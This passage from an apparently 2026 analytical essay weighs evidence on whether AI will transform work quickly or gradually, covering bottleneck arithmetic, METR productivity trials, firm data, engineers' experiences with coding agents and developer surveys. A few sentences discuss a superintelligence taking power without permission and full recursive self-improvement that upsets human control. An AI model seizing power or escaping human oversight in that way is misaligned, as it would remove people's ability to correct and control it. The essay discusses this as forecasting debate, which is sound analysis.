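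The kind of bottleneck also matters. If the remaining 30 percent is work that a person has to do, it limits how much each person can produce. If it is waiting time, as in a clinical trial, it delays each drug but doesn't limit the number of drugs, because many trials can run at once if there are enough patients and money. The first drugs from an AI boom might therefore arrive late, with many more soon after.

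The ceiling of 3.3 holds only while the share of work AI can't do stays at 30 percent, and that share may fall. If AI learns to do half of that work, the ceiling rises to 6.7, and if only 3 percent remains, it rises to 33. The two sides mostly disagree about how much of the remaining work AI will eventually do.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, test their argument for gradual change on software engineering, where rapid change should be easier than in most professions. AI is further along in software than in other professions, programmers adopted it quickly, and few regulations limit its use. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that the team has checked and will answer for. AI has taken over much of the execution, but people still have to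 work out what users need and take responsibility for the result, and both require understanding the system.

The essay cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. If agents really made writing code eight times as fast, the formula above implies that it had taken up about 26 percent of the work. With that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 36 percent. Earlier studies estimated the share at 9 to 61 percent. Lines of code are a crude measure, though, because agents can write more lines than necessary. If the true speed-up was only threefold, writing code had taken up about 35 percent of the work, and instant coding would raise releases by at most a little over 50 percent.

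Narayanan and Kapoor also looked into three rounds of layoffs in 2026 that company leaders or the press had linked to AI:

- Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February. It had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under severe financial pressure.
- Snap cut about 1,000 in April, after an activist investor demanded savings. The cuts included 150 varied jobs in its augmented reality division, which is not the pattern they would expect if AI were replacing programmers.
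- Intuit, which makes accounting software, cut 3,000 in May. Its chief executive said that AI had nothing to do with it.

In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent said they had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent said they had done so because of AI they had put to use. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file notices of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers who had lost their jobs.

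The New York figure is probably too low, since companies have little reason to volunteer the information. Narayanan and Kapoor say that layoffs are the wrong thing to measure anyway, because employers who need fewer people tend to hire more slowly. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After five years at that rate, the profession would be about 14 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. Most of the people affected would be those who were never hired, so layoff notices would not include them.

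The study couldn't measure self-employment, so some of the missing engineers may have started their own businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect cheaper software to create much more demand for it, which could increase demand for engineers too. They contrast this with farming, where machines destroyed most of the jobs because people can eat only so much.

The account is least convincing about the future of human decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision well, everyone can get such decisions made cheaply, and human judgement becomes valuable for higher-level decisions. They see no end to this process, but that assumes people will always be better than AI at the next level up, which advocates of rapid change deny.

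Human accountability is partly a choice. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts blog post analysing the original essay, reduces the case for gradual change to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies, and a choice to keep people in charge even when it would be tempting not to. A company could skip human checks, much as Uber ignored taxi laws, and undercut its more careful rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that liability law already discourages this and that governments can strengthen it.

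### From automated tasks to faster progress

Narayanan extended the argument to AI research in September 2026, in a note about Anthropic's chart of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. He argued that delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, speeding up progress and setting off an intelligence explosion are different things, and that none guarantees the next.

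Narayanan's main evidence comes from software development. A year earlier, many people had expected output to increase enormously once AI wrote nearly all the code. AI now does so on many teams, but they release software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects a similar result in AI research, with people handing over the tasks they can specify and still having to do the essential but hard-to-define work between them.

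Individual researchers have become more productive, yet by most measures science as a whole has slowed down. Narayanan calls this the production-progress paradox and thinks AI could make it worse, because researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. Epoch AI similarly argues that the benefit of large numbers of automated researchers depends on how well they can divide up the work, since two teams that independently make the same discovery have produced only one discovery.

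Rising costs may also slow AI progress. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), an essay on the blog Noahpinion, describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

A few weeks after Narayanan's note, METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. This counts against part of the argument, since automation seems to have sped up progress at one company. Narayanan could fairly reply that benchmark scores are not the same as scientific progress, but Narayanan also says that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, which makes the claim very hard to test while it matters. The doubt about an intelligence explosion holds up better, because a single doubling is far short of runaway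 progress.

Narayanan makes an exception for "full" recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop. That could upset the balance of control between people and AI, and Narayanan thinks regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. This is a change of emphasis from 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to AI researchers, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

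Many of the obstacles to rapid change lie outside the AI. Even a system that can redesign itself still has to gather some knowledge from the world. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers one version of this objection, that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

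### The argument from priors

The philosopher Dan Williams, who calls this kind of scepticism "responsible", starts with the *prior*, which is how likely someone thinks a claim is before looking at the specific evidence. Advocates predict that the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen in the next few years. Such things almost never happen, so Williams thinks the evidence for this one needs to be extraordinary.

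People can reason correctly from the same evidence and still reach very different conclusions if their initial estimates differ. Suppose the evidence is 20 times as likely to appear if the advocates are right as if they are wrong. Someone who initially gave the advocates a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right should now give them about 2 percent. Someone who began at 1 in 100 should now be at about 17 percent, and someone who began at 1 in 10 should be at about 69 percent.

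History doesn't provide an obvious prior for rapid change. Most years bring no transformation, which suggests a very low prior, but most years also don't bring machines that can do a growing share of intellectual work, and nobody has a track record of predicting what happens in years that do. The rarity of past transformations is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it doesn't determine how strong that evidence should be.

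The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, recalls Tyler Cowen's column of 3 March 2020. Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus, and "base-raters", who thought the very bad scenarios unlikely because the world rarely changes so quickly. The growthers were right. One example proves little, and the reply also mentions the unfounded panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, but the coronavirus case shows that a low prior can be a poor reason to ignore a trend already under way.

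Williams thinks that even if the prior for rapid change is low, the chance that the advocates are right should weigh heavily on collective decisions. The concession that they are right about the direction of change is less useful for planning, because planners also need to know how large the change will be.

### Jobs and growth so far

Smith reported in March 2026 that American output per hour had been growing at 2.5 to 3 percent a year since late 2023, compared with 1 to 2 percent in the late 2010s, while job growth was terrible. This looks a little like AI beginning to replace workers, but the biggest swing in productivity was in manufacturing, which doesn't fit the idea that chatbots are replacing office workers. The economist Ernie Tedeschi attributes much of the swing to the construction of data centres. Companies were also running their machines for longer hours.

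AI is adding to growth through investment, but economists disagree about how much. Estimates of its share of American growth in 2025 ran from 92 percent to about zero, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. The difference comes mostly from imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, and roughly three-quarters of the cost of a data centre is equipment, much of it made in Asia.

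Jason Furman, a former White House economist, discussed the AI boom with Krugman (2026) on 12 November in *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman*. Furman put the boom's contribution to growth at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. He also estimated that about 75 percent of data centre investment was imported. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* gives a lower figure from the consultancy Capital Economics, about 0.3 points in 2025, which covers AI investment alone. The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from stock market gains, which have made many Americans richer and encouraged them to spend.

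None of these figures measures what people achieve by using AI. A data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. CBS News reports that the productivity gains and profits investors expect are still largely unrealised. Bernstein, another former White House economist, says the industry has revenue of just under $300 billion but would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the spending. Bernstein still thinks AI might transform productivity.

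This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but many advocates would expect it at this stage too. *AI 2027* places the major upheaval after AI has taken over AI research, which hasn't happened yet. Statistics showing little disruption in 2026 are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but only weak evidence about 2028.

Even if AI spreads steadily for years, people could lose their jobs all at once. Furman's greatest fear is that companies will lay people off in a recession and never rehire them, because by then AI can do enough of the work.

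### Could AI remove the obstacles itself?

In its summer 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project accepts that there will be laggards but denies that they matter much. Its central claim is that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and will eventually be capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. A system that could do everything humans do could also do the deciding, checking and reorganising, so the persistent 30 percent in the bottleneck arithmetic would shrink towards zero.

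The reply also argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy software, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. This answers the sepsis example well, because individuals adopted AI without waiting for their institutions to buy it. It answers the point about working hours less well, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts as a user.

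The *AI 2027* argument depends on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the armed forces, not by most doctors. The companies know the technology best, face little regulation and already use their own models, so the usual delays barely apply to them. According to the reply, once they have superintelligence, it could help with the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

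Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the AI Futures Project thinks self-driving cars took decades because the software learned inefficiently from its data. It also thinks future AI could learn at least as efficiently as people. That would remove some of the delay in learning from the world, but even a very quick learner would have to wait for the results of a five-year drug trial.

The claim about red tape is the weakest part of the reply. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of leaving it alone are obvious. Plenty of intelligent people would like to modernise it but lack the authority, the money or the agreement of everyone involved, and a cleverer proposal might not get them any of these. A superintelligence would have to be far more persuasive than any human to get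 its way, or else take power without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Neither side has much evidence, because the machines in question don't exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point because they felt that most of it didn't engage with their argument.

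The AI Futures Project agrees that AI's role in research will grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins, but it doesn't find this reassuring. In its reply, it compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is also gradual and continuous but which nobody should want to ski down.

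## Sceptical engineers: their reasons, and what use of the tools has shown

Most sceptics who write software for a living use coding agents, and many would hate to give them up. Their doubts come from what happens after the code is written, when other people have to understand it, change it, keep it running for years and respond when it breaks.

### Why more code is not always better

Lin writes in *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* that "code is liability." Lin has programmed almost daily for more than two decades and thinks AI can make a programmer many times faster. But every extra line may contain a bug, and whoever changes the program later has to read it. Reading is the hard part, because programmers rarely write down why they chose one approach over another. For example, a strange-looking line may be there to work around a fault in somebody else's product.

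Lin gives rough scores for the effort involved: 6 for thinking a change through, 3 for writing it and 10 for reading someone else's code. Making the change by hand therefore takes 9. Handing the thinking and writing to an AI cuts them to 1 each, but the programmer then has to review unfamiliar code, which Lin scores at 20, bringing the total to 22. These scores are one person's guesses, and they assume that the programmer reads everything. If the programmer skips the review, the total is only 2. That is why *vibe coding*, accepting an AI's code without reading it, suits a hobby project much better than a bank's software.

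Simon Willison, a programmer who uses agents heavily and writes about them, thinks that people who put their name to code should understand it, ideally well enough to explain it to others. A former engineering manager, replying to Cal Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, described losing that understanding. The manager used Anthropic's Claude Fable to fix a nasty bug and spent several days reviewing the fix, which then passed a strict team review. A week later the manager could barely explain it, and decided to go back to coding by hand. The code was fine, so a more accurate model would not have solved the problem.

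Narayanan and Kapoor cite figures from open-source programmers who let researchers log their sessions with agents. Only 44 percent of the agents' code survived into the changes the programmers saved. Vibe-coded changes introduced security holes at nine times the rate of changes people made without AI. The programmers volunteered, so they may not be typical.

### Why rare failures matter so much

Nobody would keep using a bank that lost their money 10 percent of the time, as Mei Nagappan points out in the University of Waterloo's *Is software engineering dead?*. An engineering manager who blogs as bjro thinks that most real expertise lies in preventing and repairing unusual failures. A fault may appear only under heavy load at two in the morning, or a security hole may exist only in the way three services interact. Engineers seldom publish what they learn from such incidents, so AI has had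 little to learn from. (bjro accepts that the gap is closing.)

Newport describes a senior engineer in Silicon Valley who wrote in January 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had converted him from scepticism. He guessed that a week's task now took him two days. Some months later he wrote again to say that features he had built with Claude Code had twice crashed his company's product, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. He has gone back to writing most of his code by hand, and uses AI for tests, throwaway scripts and other narrow jobs.

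He could have been right both times. A task that takes two days instead of five saves three days. Suppose a crash sets the company back the equivalent of 100 days' work, in repairs and lost customers. If using the agent adds a 3 percent chance of a crash to each task, the expected loss is also three days, which cancels the saving. Yet more than half of the people who took that risk would finish their first 20 tasks without a crash, and would reasonably think the agent was worth using. The 100 days and the 3 percent are invented, and a company that can undo a bad change within minutes would lose far less. But a few months without a crash are poor evidence about a failure that happens once or twice a year.

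### Brooks's argument

In "No Silver Bullet" (1986), the computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulty of software into two parts. *Accidental* difficulty comes from the tools, such as clumsy programming languages, and better tools can remove it. *Essential* difficulty belongs to the problem itself, because someone has to work out exactly what the program should do in every situation. Brooks predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, though some people already hoped that AI would.

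The prediction rests on the same arithmetic as other bottleneck arguments. Removing accidental difficulty can make the whole job ten times as fast only if that difficulty accounts for at least 90 percent of the work. The highest estimate Narayanan and Kapoor cite for the share of a developer's time spent coding is 61 percent. At that share, even instant coding would make the whole job only about 2.6 times as fast.

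Lin makes a similar argument from information theory. Someone who asks an AI for a login page leaves it to guess the colour of the button, the security checks and much else. Asking for a blue button narrows the range of possible pages but still leaves the shade open. Somebody has to make each decision that matters, because a prompt can't convey a decision that nobody has made, however well it is worded. People have the same trouble with each other. In *Software Engineering is dead (again)*, the blogger fffej describes asking a colleague to put a case study on the web, and the colleague published fffej's own email as a downloadable file.

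Coding agents do best when people have already settled the essential questions. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used AI to rebuild a popular web framework, Next.js, in a week. Lin attributes this largely to the original developers' extensive automatic tests, which specified how the framework should behave. Willison describes a similar case at Shopify. Its chief executive, Tobias Lütke, had an agent run about 120 experiments on a 20-year-old piece of the company's software, which became 53 percent faster on its benchmarks. The software came with 974 tests, so the agent could find out at once whether it had broken anything. Both cases fit Brooks's argument, since people had done the specifying years earlier.

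But agents also help with the essential part. Brooks himself recommended building quick prototypes, because customers often don't know what they want until they try something. Agents make prototypes very easy to build, and one of Newport's readers says this helps work out what is worth building. Willison, commenting on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, said that AI also helped him decide what to build and check the result, although his value still depended on how deeply he understood the problem and the solution. Even Lin, who doubts that language models can do much beyond the patterns in their training data, grants that they can combine existing pieces into something new, as software engineers do every day.

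Brooks's distinction is still useful, but it no longer gives a firm limit on how much a tool can help. He calculated that limit by assuming that tools do none of the essential work. If AI does some of it, the limit rises, and only measurements can show by how much.

### Earlier predictions of the end of programming

Programmers have been told before that they would soon be unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that when the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL appeared, between the 1950s and the 1970s, there were prominent hopes that each would let ordinary people program. The makers of low-code tools, which let people build applications mostly by arranging blocks on a screen, later made similar promises. fffej adds that if writing code were the hard part, companies would have sent most of the work to cheaper countries decades ago. Instead, the number of programmers in the United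 States grew from almost none around 1950 to millions.

Although the profession as a whole grew, programming in the narrow sense was already in decline before AI. American statisticians count programmers, who mainly turn other people's designs into code, separately from software engineers, who do more of the deciding and checking. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of programmers has been shrinking and that they earn much less than software engineers.

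This history is a good reason to be wary of the next announcement, but a coding agent differs from a language like COBOL in how much its output needs checking. COBOL relies on a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and compilers are so dependable that programmers almost never read what they produce. Programmers still have to read an agent's code if the software matters, and much of the sceptics' case depends on that. If agents became as dependable as compilers, most of Lin's 20 points of reviewing effort would disappear.

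### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known test of programmers' own impressions of AI tools took place in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

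The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, which took about two hours on average. A random draw decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers had to define each task before the draw, so they could not make AI look more productive by splitting one job into several. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available.

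Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted a cut of nearly 40 percent.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, and misjudged only the effect of AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and apparently doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which might explain why it felt faster, but the researchers found no clear evidence for this.

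Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found support for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects and the unreliability of the AI. They warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal. One participant, Domenic Denicola, had an unusual programming job: he was working on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

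Another participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, admitted to keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. By 2026, it was a mistake to cite it as a measure of current tools. The gap between what the developers felt and what the researchers measured still matters, because people still report how much faster they feel.

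### What later studies found

METR began a second trial in August 2025 but had to abandon its design. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers refused to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

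The trial still collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and AI now cut their time by an estimated 18 percent. The estimate for the 47 newcomers was 4 percent. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped more than this, since the missing people and tasks were the ones most likely to benefit, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

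Others have both overstated and understated the second trial's findings. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned about posts that presented an 18 percent productivity boost as established. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an academic review, called the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, although it had moved from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers and, using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, estimated a speed-up of about 20 percent.

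Self-reported gains are much larger. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though it matters little to the project.

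The respondents also estimated that in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. They and the trial's participants were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could see the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

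Even a gain for each programmer may not become a gain for the company. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30 percent and *pull requests* (batches of changes submitted for review) by 23 percent. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more code back for revision.

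Other data fit this pattern. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, whose individual gains had persisted by May 2026, while review times, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster. The study of 100,000 GitHub developers that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on also examined mobile apps separately and found no increase in how much people used them. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports a 20 percent rise in releases for agents that work alongside the programmer, compared with the 30 percent that Narayanan and Kapoor give.

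| Study | Who | When | What it measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | 16 developers | February–June 2025 | Time per task | 19% longer |
| METR's second trial | 10 returning developers | From August 2025 | Time per task | 18% shorter, very uncertain |
| METR's second trial | 47 new developers | From August 2025 | Time per task | 4% shorter, very uncertain |
| METR's survey | 349 technical workers | February–April 2026 | Workers' own estimates of speed | 3 times as fast |
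| Chen and Stratton | 718 firms | January 2021–March 2026 | Finished tasks | No significant rise |

The company records are the sceptics' best evidence because they measure completed work and don't rely on anyone's feelings. But Chen and Stratton's data stop in March 2026, only a few months after the agents improved sharply, and firms may need longer to reorganise how they review code. AI can also do some of the reviewing. One of Newport's readers has OpenAI's agent, Codex, check Claude's work, and reports that everything built this way is running fine.

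### The winter of 2025–26

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, became the best-known convert. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. Asked why people were not already using agents in place of employees, he said, "they just don't work". He said agents could not remember what people taught them or operate a computer well enough. His estimate of a decade, he said, came from intuition after some 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

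Karpathy went from writing about 80 percent of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80 percent to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Business Today (2025) quoted him in late December as saying that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In February 2026, in a post that Willison reproduces, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

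Karpathy's reversal was narrower than it sounds. In October he was already using Claude and Codex every day and called them extremely impressive. When he said agents did not work, he meant that nobody could hire one like an intern, which is a much higher standard than writing good code under supervision. After changing his mind, he still complained that agents made wrong assumptions, failed to ask questions and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He said the main benefit was being able to take on more projects, and that working faster mattered less.

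Newport surveyed more than 300 software developers that winter, and most described the same move from writing code to instructing agents. Their answers are good evidence that working habits changed very quickly, but weaker evidence about results, since the engineer who later crashed his company's product had described the same move in January. Newport says he increasingly hears from disillusioned engineers, but he does not say how many have gone back to writing code themselves.

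The replies to Newport's essay suggest why good programmers disagree. People who started new projects were mostly delighted. One has built several since the start of the year, and a few bring in real revenue. Another reader had been just as enthusiastic about a new project, then tried Claude Code on a complicated old system for reinsurance contracts. Claude Code's changes looked sensible, but the reader had to redo most of them, including one that worked for a single case and broke all the others.

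In January 2026 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos said that AI coding tools "don't work for business logic or with existing code". PPC Land (2026) reports that programmers replied with counterexamples or called it a "skill issue", meaning that he did not know how to use the tools. Lütke's success with old code shows that Domingos's claim was too sweeping. But the reinsurance programmer's trouble was real, and it had much in common with the difficulties METR's developers had in 2025.

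### Do sceptics judge outdated models?

Advocates often reply that sceptics have tried only old or free versions of AI. Vivek Haldar, in *Confessions of an AI Hype-Bro*, says that expectations formed four months ago are already out of date. In April 2026 Karpathy described a growing gap between people who saw ChatGPT's free voice mode answer silly questions badly and those who paid for Codex and watched it restructure a whole program in an hour. Willison pointed out that the voice mode ran on a much older model, with a reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024.

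METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives this complaint some support. METR gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and up to eight working hours to make a model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The two models came out roughly four months apart, so Haldar's rule of thumb looks reasonable. But this was a pilot with a single task, and speed is easier for an AI to improve because it is easy to measure.

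Engineers' experience of the tools also depends on how much they can spend. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, and that the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Few programmers elsewhere have budgets like that. An OpenAI researcher can run many more attempts and keep the best, and so might have a very different experience from an engineer using the same model on a monthly subscription.

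The complaint is fair to people who tried a free chatbot once and gave up, but it works badly against many professional sceptics. The manager who could not explain a fix was using Claude Fable, and another of Newport's readers says that even Fable 5 produces code that works but is poorly made. METR's developers mostly used the best models of early 2025 and still misjudged the effect, so people can use an up-to-date model and still judge it poorly. METR also found little sign that lack of skill was the problem. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down by a similar amount, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use.

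Advocates can also use this complaint to dismiss any study they dislike. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026 and the current version of their paper is from August, by which time Haldar would consider the tools in it obsolete. If advocates applied the same rule fairly, they would have to discard the favourable studies as well. A more useful question is whether a better model would remove the particular obstacle. It would probably reduce bugs and review time, but it would do less for someone who is responsible for code they no longer understand.

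### What first-hand use can show

A programmer who watches an agent finish a difficult job knows, without a trial, that it can. First-hand use is also a good way to discover faults that tests miss, such as an agent's habit of guessing when it ought to ask. But it is a poor way to measure the size of a gain, as METR's developers found, and an even poorer way to estimate the risk of rare failures. It is also a poor guide to a whole company's output, because every programmer could truthfully report writing code faster while the company finished hardly any more work.

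Experience is no better as a guide to the future. Karpathy had about 15 years in the field and used agents daily, yet he did not foresee how much his own work would change within two months. bjro had very rudely dismissed Dario Amodei's forecast about AI-written code, and later decided a narrow version of it was not so absurd. Programmers who were amazed in December 2025 could be equally wrong about how fast the next change will come, and they have no special knowledge of hospitals or courts.

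If software is one of the easiest places for AI to speed up work, the small gains in finished software up to early 2026 are a reason to expect slower change in most other professions. They are much weaker evidence about the advocates' central prediction, which concerns research inside a few AI companies. OpenAI estimates that its agents could complete 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. An engineer at an insurance company might be right that agents have barely changed the work there and still not know whether that share will keep rising.

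## How technical forums receive claims of overnight change

The evidence on how technical forums view AI is more mixed than their reputation for contempt suggests. Most developers use AI, but their opinions of it are divided, and many trust it only when they can check its work. When someone announces that everything has just changed, developers often can't check the claim.

### What people post

In an early study, a University of Rochester team led by the computer scientist Jiebo Luo gathered 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, over roughly the six months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The team used ChatGPT and other language software to sort the comments by theme and sentiment, so ChatGPT helped classify opinions about itself. The team found that the technology community was more strongly divided about AI than the general public. This finding is dated because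 the comments predate capable coding agents.

Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, used human labelling and software to identify trust and distrust in 197,618 posts from 39 subreddits. About 31 percent of posts expressed trust and the public remains largely divided, according to *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, a summary of the published version from Drexel University, where most of the researchers work. The other 69 percent of posts did not all express distrust, since a post could express neither. People most often based their attitude on personal experience. Pessianzadeh and colleagues found that industry professionals and technology leaders mostly expressed trust, while distrust was more common among AI ethicists, journalists and the general public.

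These two studies' findings about technical people can both be true, because a group can be more favourable than the public on average and also more divided. The studies also measured different things, sentiment in one and trust in the other.

Both studies count posts, and a few prolific users can write many of them. People who are delighted or furious are also more likely to post than people who find AI moderately useful. Neither study covers Hacker News, a forum where programmers share and argue about articles, so neither can show what its users think as a group.

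### What developers say in surveys

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, published its latest annual survey on 6 October 2026. According to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026), the survey drew 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries between 23 June and 5 August. Of the 17,464 people who answered the question about use, 65.9 percent used coding assistants or agents. Almost half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6 percent would trust it with important decisions. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports that 78.7 percent considered it important for AI to cite sources for the code or technical answers it gave them. When they recommended a technology, 17 percent gave reliability, performance and stability as the reason, and 2 percent gave AI features.

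A year earlier, Stack Overflow (2025) had announced that trust in AI was at an all-time low. The 2026 survey had a new section on trust and asked about it differently, so its results don't show that trust has recovered. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the question about use changed too, and that Stack Overflow finds its respondents mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. A programmer who now asks Claude everything has little reason to visit Stack Overflow, so the survey probably misses some of the keenest AI users.

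Use has risen much faster than trust. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey from April, 37 percent of respondents used AI agents at work every day, up from 14 percent in 2025. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) found that 49 percent of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30 percent of weekly users, and that the most experienced developers distrusted it most. Using the tools may increase trust, or people who distrust them may use them less, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

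JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found even wider use in its survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. Ninety percent used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68 percent used them daily, according to ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* (2026). The difference is probably partly because JetBrains surveyed professionals, while anyone can answer Stack Overflow's survey.

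IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) gives the main results of JetBrains' full report, which came out in November and had 28,945 respondents. Among developers who regularly use AI, 76 percent said they coded faster. But 58 percent of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI's work, and 42 percent spent more time correcting or rewriting it. Among developers with one or two years' experience, 60 percent thought AI's solutions were better than their own. Even among those with 16 years or more, 47 percent thought so. The gap may exist because AI has to write better code to beat veterans, not because veterans are stubborn.

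Developers who distrust AI's code do not always check it. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports a survey in which 96 percent of developers did not fully trust AI's code to work correctly, yet fewer than half said they reviewed it before saving it to the project. The survey came from Sonar, which sells software for reviewing code. Full trust is also a high standard, and few programmers would say they fully trusted their colleagues' code either.

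The State of Devs survey, which 5,463 people answered between July and September, found developers divided over AI. The counts in *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »* (2026), an article on the French site Developpez, give 50 percent positive, 39 percent negative and 11 percent neutral. (The article's own percentages, 49 positive and 42 negative, don't match its counts.) Entirely negative respondents outnumbered entirely positive ones by 314 to 150, so a forum that mostly attracted people with the strongest views would seem much more hostile to AI than developers as a whole.

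### Disliking the tools and disliking the pitch

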